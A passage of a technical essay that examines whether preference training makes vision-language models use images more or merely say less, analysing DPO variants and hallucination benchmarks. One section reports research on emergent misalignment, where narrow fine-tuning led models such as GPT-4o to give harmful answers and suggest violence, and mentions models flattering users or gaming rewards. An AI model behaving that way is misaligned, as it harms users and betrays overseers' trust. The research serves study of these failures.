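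The team found signs of this in practice. They took 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised and measured how probable each model found them. Ordinary DPO hardly changed these probabilities. Their own method, OPA-DPO, increased them substantially. It works as follows:

1. The model in training answers questions about images.
2. GPT-4V corrects the errors, with as few changes as possible.
3. The model learns to reproduce the corrected answers, along with reference answers from an existing dataset, through ordinary training on the next word.
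4. The resulting model becomes the starting point and the reference for preference training.

The final step uses a three-part loss, much like mDPO's. One part trains the model to prefer the corrected and reference answers to its original answer, with more weight on sentences that contained errors. Another compares the same answer given the true image and given an image with 30% of its pixels masked. The third is an anchor. Step 3 ensures that the model could plausibly write the chosen answers. The image comparison adds a term that the model can't lower using the text alone.

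The contributions of these parts are easiest to see in the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Training | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Steps 1 to 3 only | 23.2% |
| Step 4 without step 3 | 22.6% |
| All steps, no image comparison | 15.4% |
| All steps | 11.6% |

Omitting step 3 raised the rate by 11 points, while omitting the image comparison raised it by about 4 points. Without the image comparison, the model also got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence in 15.7% of its descriptions, compared with 0.6% for the full method. The comparison therefore reduces repetition, in addition to any improvement in how the model uses the image.

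Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, took both answers from the model and used no image term. Their method, ViPSy, compares images only to prepare the preference pairs. The model describes a photograph several times, and an image generator makes a new picture from each description. A larger vision-language model, the judge, compares each picture with the photograph and lists the objects they share. The model then writes eight new descriptions with this list as a hint, and the judge selects the best- and worst-supported ones as the pair. During DPO, the model sees only the original photograph and question, without the hint.

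The same model writes both descriptions with the same hint, so training can't favour the chosen one for having a different author's style. But training uses the ordinary DPO loss, which the model can still lower by learning any remaining differences in the text.

ViPSy nevertheless produced some of the lowest hallucination scores of any method. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average over five error measures from AMBER and Object HalBench fell from 25.2 to 3.7. The average was 7.1 without the hint, and between 11.2 and 16.0 when stronger models wrote the descriptions instead. Taking the answers from the model itself therefore mattered more than the hint, which supports the argument behind OPA-DPO. In the same comparison, 4.0% of descriptions on Object HalBench contained a false object after ViPSy, compared with 8.6% after OPA-DPO. A model can evidently reach a very low score without any training term that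 compares images.

### Removing the expected object

Most of these datasets contain ordinary photographs, so the usual answer is often right. In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead trained on counterfactual images made by removing an object typical of the scene, such as the sink in a bathroom.

A detection program was used to find and mask an object, repeatedly, until the program could no longer find it. The model then described the masked image ten times. If at least five descriptions still mentioned the object, the image went into the training set. The rest of the scene was still visible, so the model's prior was strong enough to produce an error on these images.

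Each pair, however, contrasts two descriptions of the same masked image. The model writes both, and they begin identically but diverge at one sentence. The chosen sentence mentions only objects that the detector finds, while the rejected one mentions at least one that it doesn't find. Because the beginnings are identical, the model can't learn from differences elsewhere in the description. The masking ensures that naming the scene's usual object is wrong for that image.

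A model could also lower the loss using the text alone, by always avoiding the usual answer. For example, it could become less likely to mention a sink in any bathroom, whether or not there is one.

The methods differ in what they compare and in what this prevents:

| Method | Answers compared | Images compared | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | Original and human correction | None | Learning from wording outside the corrections |
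| mDPO | Better and worse | True and cropped | Lowering the image term through text |
| Image-DPO | None | True and corrupted | Lowering any part of the loss through text |
| OPPO | Better and worse | Magnified, true and noisy | Lowering the image terms by treating the three versions alike |
| P2-DPO | Written from clearer and poorer images | Added crop and erased region | Lowering the calibration term through text |
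| OPA-DPO | Corrected or reference, and original | True and masked | Chosen answers foreign to the model; lowering the image term through text |
| ViPSy | Best and worst of the model's own | None | Differences in authorship between the answers |
| HII-DPO | Without and with an absent object | None | Success by naming the object that the scene suggests |

Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried using their masked images the way mDPO uses crops. They took the training data of SENTINEL, an earlier method whose pairs also diverge at a single sentence, and added comparisons between the original and masked images for the same answer. They tested the resulting models on about 800 new masked images, with one task asking for a description of the image and the other asking whether the missing object was visible.

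| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Mentions the missing object | Says "yes" when asked about it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 52.2% |
| mDPO | 53.2% | 50.7% |
| SENTINEL | 38.8% | 38.3% |
| HII-DPO | 18.8% | 28.1% |
| SENTINEL with masked-image comparisons | 8.6% | 13.5% |

Comparing images reduced these errors more than comparing answers did, although the two versions also used different additional data. The gap between mDPO and the last row suggests that what the corrupted image lacks matters a great deal. A random crop removes many things at once, while a masked image removes the one object the answer should depend on. But the correct answer in this test is always that the object is absent, so a model that never mentioned typical objects would make no errors.

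The team still preferred to compare answers, because the version that compared images did slightly worse on general VQA tests. They give a plausible explanation for the lower scores. Suppose the chosen answer describes a bathroom with a sink, a mirror and a blue towel, and the corrupted image lacks only the sink. The image term makes the whole answer less probable for that image, including the true statements about the mirror and the towel. The model may then learn to say less about images. mDPO's crops can cause the same problem whenever part of the answer is still true of the crop. Comparing only the words about the sink would avoid this, but the standard image term applies to the whole answer.

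## What rules could a model learn from such training?

A model that stops reporting sinks in bathrooms without them may have learned to rely more on the picture, but several other rules would produce the same change. Preference training doesn't determine how a model comes to favour the better answer or image. At least six rules would lower the loss on some of the pairs developers use, but they lead to different answers on other pictures.

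### Six rules that fit the same pairs

Take a clear photograph of a bathroom from which a developer has removed the sink, and ask a model whether there is a sink. Suppose the numbers are the same as in the banana example: a prior of 19 to 1 for a sink adds 2.94 to the log-odds of "yes", and the photograph subtracts 3.91. A model that gives evidence half its weight has log-odds of about +1 and wrongly answers "yes". Each of these changes would bring the log-odds to about −1, which means a 28% probability of a sink:

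- **A larger evidence weight:** prior + 1 × evidence = 2.94 − 3.91
- **A constant added to "no":** prior + ½ × evidence − 1.96 = 2.94 − 1.96 − 1.96
- **A smaller prior:** ⅓ × prior + ½ × evidence = 0.98 − 1.96

Other tests can show which change the training made, although this photograph can't. Suppose a clear photograph shows a bicycle in a bathroom, and the model's prior is 19 to 1 against a bicycle. With the larger evidence weight or the smaller prior, the model gives "yes" a probability of 72%. With the constant, that probability is only 5%, so the model wrongly answers "no". If the model gets no image, the evidence term is zero, so the larger evidence weight leaves the probability of a sink at 95%, while the constant and the smaller prior both lower it to 73%.

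The constant turns a "yes" into a "no" only when the log-odds were between 0 and 1.96, so it makes the model answer "no" in uncertain cases. The smaller prior makes the model give less weight to what is typical of a scene. Training could also reverse the prior. If the multiplier were −1 instead of ⅓, the model would answer "no" about a clearly visible sink in an ordinary bathroom.

A model can also hallucinate less by mentioning fewer objects. Suppose each object it mentions has a 5% chance of being absent from the picture, independently of the others. A description that names ten objects then has a 40% chance of including at least one that is absent, compared with 23% for a description that names five. The model's hallucination rate falls by almost half, although it recognises objects no better than before.

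Because mDPO and Image-DPO compare images, they could also teach a model to detect damage such as cropping or blur and lower the probability of every detailed answer when it is present, without changing how the model treats undamaged photographs.

Finally, a model could learn what good answers in the training data sound like and imitate them whenever a prompt resembles the training prompts. This would explain why Bunny gained as much from DPO without images as with them.

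| Rule | Clear conflict image | Clear ordinary image | Blurred image | No image | New task: counting an animal's legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give image evidence more weight | Better for missing and for unexpected objects | Correct, with more confidence | Returns to the prior as the blur increases | Same as before training | Fewer prior-driven counts |
| Say less | Fewer false objects, but also fewer true ones | Fewer true objects | Shorter description | Shorter description | No change |
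| Deny objects when unsure | Better for missing objects, worse for unexpected ones | Denies more objects that are hard to see | More "no", whether or not the object is there | More "no" | No change |
| Distrust what is typical | Better for missing and for unexpected objects | Less confident, or wrong if the prior is reversed | Unusual answer too often | Usual answer less often | Usual count less often, even for ordinary animals |
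| Notice damage to the image | No change | No change | Avoids detailed answers, even if the detail is visible | Avoids detailed answers if it treats a missing image as damage | No change |
| Recognise the trained task | Better only on prompts like those in training | Answers in the trained style | Answers in the trained style | Answers in the trained style | No change |

A trained model may follow a mixture of these rules. A rule may also apply more narrowly than the table implies. For example, training could increase the evidence weight for questions about objects but leave it unchanged for questions about numbers.

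### Why the training might teach a narrow rule

Neural networks often learn a simpler rule than the one their developers intended. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut if it works on data like the training data but fails when the data change. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used the shape, the position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. New pictures made the same way could not show which rule it had learned. When the team moved the shapes to other positions, the network did no better than chance, so it had learned the positions.

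Geirhos and colleagues point out that the usual loss for training classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple rule that works. The network's design also matters. A convolutional network could not have used position in this way, because it applies the same operations everywhere in a picture. Image-DPO's loss likewise blocks shortcuts that use only the text, but it doesn't prevent a model from learning to detect blur.

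The team recommends that researchers not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut could explain the result. In their example, rats seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, but researchers found that the rats were smelling the paint. For preference training, researchers would need to show that a model isn't following one of the cruder rules in the table before concluding that it weighs evidence better. This recommendation concerns the burden of proof and is not evidence that these models learned a shortcut.

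Training may also fail to select the intended rule even when nothing in the data favours a shortcut. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data but may differ elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not predict its score on the pixelated ones.

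D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing when they varied only the last stage of training. They fine-tuned ten models to detect eye disease, each with different random starting values, and the models' accuracy varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Two runs of the same preference training might also end with different rules, so testing a single run on a new kind of conflict is weak evidence of what the method usually teaches.

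Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, looked for a shortcut in preference training itself. They measured how much training raised the log-probability of an answer when the model had the image and when it had only the text. The difference shows how the image's contribution to that answer changed:

change in the image's contribution = gain with the image − gain without the image

Chen and Li first studied LLaVA-1.5-7B during instruction tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns from example answers about images. The gains with and without the image were nearly identical, so the image's contribution barely grew. During DPO on the human-corrected RLHF-V data, the preferred answers gained more without the image than with it, so the image's contribution to them shrank. They conclude that language bias arises because training aligns images and text poorly and improves the model's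 use of text more than its use of images.

A gain without the image isn't always a fault, because any training on descriptions teaches a model their vocabulary and format, which makes similar descriptions more probable with or without an image. The gap was also more favourable to the image in a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

Chen and Li's human evaluation is more informative because it shows which errors changed. Three people counted the errors in descriptions of 100 photographs. Ordinary DPO greatly reduced the number of absent objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned, but it increased nearly every other kind of error, such as wrong attributes, numbers and relations. If the model had learned to give more weight to the evidence, these errors should have fallen too. The pattern fits a rule about which objects to name. However, the evaluators counted errors per description, so a model that named fewer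 objects and said more about each could make more of the other errors without being less accurate.

Whether this training teaches a model to say less seems to depend on the model. After DPO on the RLHF-V data, the share of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's descriptions with a hallucination fell from 52.8% to 30.3% on AMBER, but it also mentioned fewer of the objects in the pictures (58.2%, down from 69.5%). LLaVA-1.5-7B also hallucinated less after DPO on the same data, but the share of objects it mentioned rose slightly, from 50.5% to 52.7% or 53.6%, depending on the version of DPO.

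Chen and Li then penalized the model for making answers more probable without the image. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered the hallucination rate from 25.9% to 18.5%, while the share of objects mentioned hardly changed. The improvement suggests that the model had been lowering its loss partly by relying on the text. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the penalty lowered the rate by only two percentage points.

### Why a narrow lesson might spread

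Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour broadly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

What the data implied about the assistant seems to have mattered more than the code itself. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models did not change in this way when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

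Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so the team thinks the training drew on something the model had already learned.

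They found a likely candidate inside GPT-4o, a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns in four open models to web texts about villains and domination. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small set of such patterns throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

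*Follow the Gradient* describes a theory in which the broad rule is more stable than the narrow one and gives a lower loss, which is a serious argument against expecting only narrow learning. If a model already represents a malicious character, adopting that character may be easier than learning to be malicious only when writing code. A model trained against hallucinations might similarly adopt the character of a careful observer.

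The effect varies between models, however. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets of harmful or incorrect answers and tested them on other subjects. On average, bad behaviour rose by 0.565 of the largest possible rise in the most affected model and by 0.001 in the least affected. The two newest models changed least, though one of them may have changed little because the fine-tuning reached too few of its components.

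Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that they were, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility among models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers about how such training works. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) seemed to show that a few good examples could undo the misalignment almost at once. Most of this effect disappeared when the team equalised the lengths of the responses.

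### Does accuracy spread in the same way?

For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on good answers to the same questions. They then tested the models' factual accuracy on other subjects. False answers rose by 0.254 on the same scale after training on bad answers and by 0.029 after training on good ones, so good answers on one subject did not make the models more accurate on others. Deception, however, fell by 0.114 after training on good answers. But these models mostly gave good answers already, so they had little to learn from more of them. A model can learn more from preference pairs that correct its own mistakes.

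In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful and trained it on 1,000 more examples. Half were ordinary helpful answers, and half were safe responses to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. The resulting models became safer in general, including on kinds of request that the team had removed from the training data.

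Narrow training can therefore improve a model's conduct more broadly. Part of the improvement could come from the models refusing more requests of every kind, much as a model can hallucinate less by saying less. But refusal alone wouldn't explain why the models also came to endorse the ethical views behind their training examples.

Experiments on honesty give mixed results. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains models to adopt an honest persona that detects misconduct in their answers. Detection carried over well to untrained topics, but fabricated statistics appeared to be an exception. The paper suggests that a model knows it is acting against the user when it flatters them or games a reward, but may not represent an invented number as false. An invented sink is probably more like an invented number, and a more honest character won't help if nothing inside the model indicates that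 the sink is missing.

Models also seem to represent truth in both general and specific ways. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity could recognise true statements across most kinds of truth, but failed on lies told to please the user. The specific representations had more effect on the model's behaviour than the general ones, so training might well act on the specific ones.

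When training makes a model more honest, the honest content of the training data may not be the reason. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), researchers tried to make models reveal facts that the models had learned to conceal. Training on ordinary chat data not designed to teach honesty also produced high honesty scores.

The analogy with emergent misalignment is weakest when it comes to what spreads across tasks. In emergent misalignment, a character spreads, and it affects which answers a model is willing to give. Evidence weight instead concerns how the model combines an image with its prior. A model could become more cautious in every task, naming fewer objects and saying "no" more often, and still give images half the weight it should. Because a crude rule can spread as widely as a good one, evidence that a rule has spread doesn't show that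 the model learned the right one.

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) reports the closest experiment on how far a lesson from images might spread. The researchers trained Gemma3-4B, a small vision-language model, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. An AI judge then scored the model's answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for misalignment. The model scored 70.7 on questions about other images and 41.2 on questions without images. When the researchers let the training change fewer parameters, the scores were 39.1 and 1.2, so the bad behaviour had spread to other images but hardly at all to text. The two sets contained different questions, which may account for some of the gap. If better use of evidence spreads in the same way, training on pictures could improve answers about other pictures but do little for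 answers that depend on written evidence.

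## Do lower hallucination scores mean that the image is used more?

Developers usually report the success of preference training as a lower hallucination score, most commonly on CHAIR, Object HalBench, AMBER, POPE or MMHal-Bench. A model can improve on any of these without using images better, and researchers have begun to measure how much of the reported progress came about this way.

### What the scores count

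CHAIR compares the objects a caption mentions with those annotators labelled in the photograph. It gives the share of object mentions that are false and the share of captions with at least one false mention. Object HalBench gives the same two rates but uses a language model to pick out the objects. Neither rate counts objects the model left out.

Suppose a model describes ten photographs that each show ten objects. It names ten objects per photograph, two of which aren't there. After training, it names only two per photograph, usually the most obvious ones. Now only 2 of the 20 objects it names are missing from the photographs, and they are in two different descriptions.

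| | Long descriptions | Short descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Objects named | 100 | 20 |
| False objects | 20 | 2 |
| Share of named objects that are false | 20% | 10% |
| Descriptions with a false object | 100% | 20% |
| Share of present objects named (coverage) | 80% | 18% |
| F1 | 80% | 30% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of named objects that are in the photograph, so it is low if either is low. The rate of false objects has halved, but the model now leaves out 82% of what the photographs show.

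The assumption about early objects is realistic. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) cites several studies in which false objects appeared more often late in a caption. *Less is More* (2024) lowered both CHAIR rates by about 23% just by removing the 20% of the training data that most harmed a model's ability to end its answer.

Repeating real objects also lowers the first CHAIR rate, because CHAIR counts every mention. A caption that mentions a real table five times and a nonexistent sink once gets a lower rate than a caption that mentions each once. In Lee's tests, 57% to 65% of object mentions repeated something the same caption had already named.

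AMBER reports coverage next to its hallucination rates, so developers who look at both can tell when a model is saying less. However, its scoring program looks for words from a fixed list and sometimes marks a true word as false. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the example of "vehicles" in *OViP* and found that these errors are more common when descriptions are varied and informative, so plain wording helps a model's score.

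POPE asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". A model can raise its score by changing how readily it says "yes". Suppose it says "yes" for 95% of the objects that are present and 25% of those that are absent, so its accuracy is 85%. Adding a constant to the log-odds of "no" might change these rates to 88% and 12%, which would raise its accuracy to 88%. If the model already said "no" too often, adding the same constant would lower its score.

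MMHal-Bench originally used a version of GPT-4 as its judge and gave it a written list of the image's contents instead of the image. Liu and colleagues found that this judge made many mistakes about details missing from the list, and replaced it with GPT-4o, which can see the image. A better judge doesn't fix the test's other problem, which is that the small model Bunny improved just as much on it when trained without the images.

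### One comparison of several trained models

Liu and colleagues ran the same tests on several released models and on models they trained themselves. All the models in the table started as LLaVA-1.5-7B. HALVA trains on altered phrases. OViP, the team's own method, compares both answers and images, and makes new pairs from the model's errors during training.

| Measure | Original | HA-DPO | HALVA | RLAIF-V | OPA-DPO | mDPO | OViP |
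|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, named objects that are false (%) | 7.1 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| AMBER, coverage (%) | 50.0 | 49.4 | 52.9 | 49.8 | 45.2 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| AMBER, F1 | 65.01 | 64.86 | 67.78 | 65.79 | 61.79 | 64.67 | 66.70 |
| Object HalBench, descriptions with a false object (%) | 51.38 | 37.15 | 43.40 | 9.35 | 6.37 | 25.45 | 33.22 |
| Object HalBench, F1 | 72.40 | 73.81 | 76.01 | 69.78 | 63.26 | 73.92 | 73.50 |
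| MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) | 1.90 | 1.95 | 2.12 | 2.54 | 2.78 | 2.55 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-Bench, open questions | 57.2 | 57.3 | 58.6 | 58.9 | 64.8 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| AMBER, yes/no questions, F1 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 86.7 | 86.1 | 87.3 |
| Four general tests, total change in points | 0 | −11.59 | −7.36 | −6.74 | −11.82 | −3.05 | +0.88 |

OPA-DPO has by far the lowest hallucination rates and also the lowest coverage. In one of the team's examples, OPA-DPO's description of a photograph leaves out the man in it. Its F1 is lower than the original model's on both AMBER and Object HalBench. Ranking these models by F1 instead of hallucination rate would move OPA-DPO from first place to last.

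Still, OPA-DPO also has the highest scores on MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench, where the model answers questions rather than only describing the image. The model therefore learned more than to write sparser descriptions, though a gain on MMHal-Bench doesn't prove that its vision improved.

The last row adds up the changes in accuracy on TextVQA (which tests reading text in photographs), RealWorldQA, MMStar and CV-Bench, so OPA-DPO's −11.82 is an average loss of about three points per test. Some of this loss may be due to format, since a model trained on long descriptions may stop giving the short answers these tests require. Lee also tested HA-DPO and RLAIF-V on MMStar and found no significant change for either, so their losses in the table must come mostly from the other three tests or from differences in how the two teams ran the tests.

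OViP lowers hallucination rates less than OPA-DPO or RLAIF-V does, but it raises coverage slightly and is the only model in the table that gains on the general tests. A second pass through the training data raised coverage to 51.6% but turned the general gain into a loss of 1.01 points. The results were clearer with the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B. After two passes, OViP had lowered the rate of false objects on AMBER from 6.5% to 3.6%, raised coverage from 51.0% to 53.7%, and raised the general total by 2.02 points. OPA-DPO lowered that total by 15.25 points, while ordinary DPO raised it by 0.12, so preference training doesn't have to reduce general ability.

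The separate rows are a better guide than the index that Liu and colleagues make from five of them. OViP after two passes ranks first on the index with 10.00, but they defined the index so that this model would score 10, by dividing each gain by OViP's gain on the same test. A gain of 1.78 in Object HalBench's F1 therefore counts as much as a gain of 3.7 on LLaVA-Bench. HALVA scores 9.08 on the index but beats OViP on both F1 scores for descriptions.

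### Making the original model stop earlier

If coverage and hallucinations both fall, that suggests the model is saying less, but not how much of the improvement comes from saying less. Lee estimated this by making LLaVA-1.5-7B stop earlier without any training. A model ends an answer by producing a special token, and Lee added a constant to that token's score at every step. Lee chose the constant so that the original model named the same share of the objects in the image as a trained model did, and then compared the two models' rates of false mentions.

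The trained models included RLAIF-V; CHAIR-DPO, whose reward was based on CHAIR itself; and CSR, which learned from its own answers. Lee used two separate sets of 500 photographs. The first four rows below are for the first set.

| | Original | RLAIF-V | CHAIR-DPO | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object mentions that are false | 14.4% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Present objects named | 80.5% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
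| Words per caption | 90 | 93 | 78 | 75 |
| Kinds of object per caption | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Improvement reproduced by stopping early, first set | – | 61% | 77% | 86% |
| Improvement reproduced by stopping early, second set | – | 58% | 61% | 74% |

Cutting the original model's captions short would therefore have been enough, alone, to produce more than half of the improvement on CHAIR for each of the three models. HA-DPO, the fourth model, improved by only 2.3 points, too little for a reliable estimate.

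The trained models' captions named fewer kinds of object than the originals but gave more detail about each. Most were not much shorter, and RLAIF-V's were longer. When Lee matched the captions by length instead of by the objects they covered, stopping early reproduced only 0% to 22% of the improvement. A developer who checked only caption length would have missed the drop in the kinds of object named.

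Lee then made the three trained models write longer captions. They recovered only 2% to 9% of the coverage they had lost, because 94% to 96% of the added object mentions were repeats. The original model's caption for the same photograph named almost half of the objects that a trained model had missed, so training had evidently suppressed many correct reports along with the false ones. The trained models dropped 36% to 51% of the objects that the original model mentioned last, compared with 3% to 7% of those it mentioned first.

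On AMBER, stopping the original model's captions early reproduced all of CSR's improvement and 64% of CHAIR-DPO's, but only 20% of RLAIF-V's. These percentages don't show what caused the improvement, because the trained models reached similar scores with long captions about few objects, while the original model did so with short captions.

RLAIF-V also did better than the others in a more direct test. Lee took the original model's captions and measured how much each trained model changed the log-probability of their object words. RLAIF-V lowered it by 6.9 nats for absent objects and 2.7 for present ones, a difference of 4.2. When Lee replaced each photograph with an unrelated one, the difference shrank to 0.85, so most of it depended on having the right image. For CHAIR-DPO, the difference was 0.52 with either photograph, and for CSR and HA-DPO it was slightly larger with the wrong one. These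 three models had learned which object words to avoid, but the test shows no sign that they did so by using the image more.

Methods that involve no training show the same trade-off. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six ways of changing how a model picks its words. On LLaVA-NeXT, methods that led the model to name fewer false objects also tended to make it name fewer real ones, with a correlation of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. These correlations are based on only a handful of methods, and two of the six preserved the share of real objects named on CHAIR. None of the six consistently improved accuracy on MMStar. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reports a similar loss for a method that changes a model's attention. Captions shrank from 61.1 to 29.6 words, and the share of objects in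 the image that they mentioned fell from 78% to 70%.

### How much POPE depends on the image

On yes/no questions, the equivalent of saying less is answering "yes" less often. Lee found that RLAIF-V answered "yes" to 33.5% of one set of POPE questions, down from 40.6% for the original model, and its accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.8%. Lee then added a constant to the original model's log-odds, chosen separately for each trained model so that the two said "yes" equally often. The adjusted original matched the accuracy of all four trained models to within 0.8 points and gave the same answer as each of them on at least 94% of the questions. Almost all of the change training made to their POPE answers could therefore come from a constant shift toward "no", which leaves the evidence weight unchanged.

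POPE may also be a poor test of vision for any model. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted image tokens before they reached the language model. With three quarters of the tokens gone, LLaVA-1.5-7B and a small Qwen3 model lost only about 3% of their accuracy. But the encoder had already mixed information from different parts of the image, so each remaining token may have carried some of what was deleted. The team therefore also blacked out three quarters of the image itself. Accuracy across seven models fell from 94–98% to 76–81%, compared with 50–57% when they were given no image.

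The experiment shows that POPE requires hardly any visual detail, so it offers little opportunity to detect an improvement in a model's use of fine detail. It is not a fault for a model to recognise a bus from a quarter of a photograph. The team's heading for the first of these results, "Vision is not Needed", goes too far, since the models were close to guessing without an image.

In another, more worrying experiment, they took questions about objects in the photograph and used an image generator to replace each object with something unrelated. The correct answer was now "no", but six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, with LLaVA-1.5-7B having the highest rate. The models apparently inferred the object from the rest of the scene, which was still there. On POPE's unedited photographs, inferring objects this way often produces the right answer.

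Vankadaru and DuTell compared yes/no answers with and without the image for LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA. On POPE, 77%, 51% and 45% of the answers, respectively, stayed the same when the image was removed. Without the image, the models mostly gave a default "yes" or "no". They were right only 44% to 56% of the time on POPE and two similar tests, so they weren't guessing from knowledge. The researchers conclude that questions whose answers didn't change can't measure a model's use of the image.

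This is too harsh for two of the three models. If a model answers every question correctly with the image, the answers that stay the same are those that were already right without it, which is about half of them on a test like POPE. The 51% and 45% are therefore about what a perfect model would show. A "no" can also stay the same because the model used the image and detected no dog.

LLaVA-NeXT's unchanged share of 77% is harder to justify. If at most 56% of its answers were right without the image and it changed only 23% of its answers when given the image, at most 79% can have been right with it, so the model kept its default answer too often. On HallusionBench, another yes/no test, all three models left 73% to 80% of their answers unchanged, well above the share that accurate answers would produce.

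### Do newer methods avoid the trade-off?

Defenders of these methods can reply that the fall in coverage was a flaw of particular models, which later work has fixed. Examples include OViP and some work from 2026. *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (2026) presents SIRA, which changes how a model chooses its words and requires no training. On AMBER, it lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained a hallucination from 33.7% to 21.6% and raised coverage from 50.7% to 53.7%. For the newer Qwen2.5-VL, the share fell from 23.6% to 20.2% and coverage hardly changed, at 47.8%.

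Nam and Jeong's preference-training method, ViPSy, reached some of the lowest hallucination scores. They report that it also raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on general benchmarks, by 6.0% on MMStar, 4.0% on CV-Bench and 31.3% on MMVP, which consists of questions about small differences between similar pictures. A model can't do well on MMVP by mentioning fewer objects, so the MMVP gain is better evidence of improved vision than any hallucination rate. A coverage figure would make that evidence stronger.

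How developers choose the preference pairs seems to matter a great deal. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on pairs of its own answers and tested it on questions about diagrams, charts and scientific reasoning. Average accuracy fell from 81.14% to 75.82% when they picked the pairs by whether the final answer was correct, but rose to 82.69% when they graded each answer against a checklist written for that question. The same kind of training can therefore damage a model or improve it, though these tests measure general ability and can't show whether the model hallucinated less.

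The reply shows that lower hallucination scores don't always come from saying less, but it leaves open whether the better models give more weight to the image. Most of these tests use ordinary photographs, where a more accurate prior would also improve scores. A model that learned more accurately which objects appear together in kitchens would name fewer false objects and more true ones, but it could still report a sink in a kitchen that has none.

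### Which rules these results exclude

HALVA and OViP must have learned more than to say less, because they named fewer false objects and more real ones. A model that had only become more reluctant to name objects would have named fewer of both. The experiment with unrelated photographs suggests the same about RLAIF-V, but replacing a photograph removes the scene along with the object, so RLAIF-V may have learned to infer more from the scene. Saying less is still the best explanation for most of the improvement in CHAIR-DPO and CSR. It may also explain OPA-DPO's description scores, though Lee did not test that model.

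None of the results rule out a constant bias towards answering "no". Such a bias fits the POPE answers of all four models that Lee tested, and it could also produce a gain of one or two points on AMBER's yes/no questions.

A model that had learned to distrust whatever is typical of a scene should have lost coverage on ordinary photographs, where the typical objects are mostly present. HALVA and OViP didn't lose coverage, which is evidence against strong distrust of this kind, but a mild form could go unnoticed. These comparisons also can't reveal sensitivity to damaged images, since the photographs were intact. HA-DPO barely changed its AMBER scores and lost almost as much as OPA-DPO on the general tests, so it is at least as plausible that it learned something specific to the trained task as that it learned to use the image better.

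## Do the gains carry over to conflicts that the training did not cover?

Most of the tests so far used the same task as the training, usually describing a photograph or answering a yes/no question about an object. If training taught a model to rely on the image in general, the model should also do better on conflicts that the training did not cover. Researchers have tested this with changes that range from small to large. The smallest change, to one sentence in the prompt, was enough to turn a gain into a loss.

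### Board games with reversed rules

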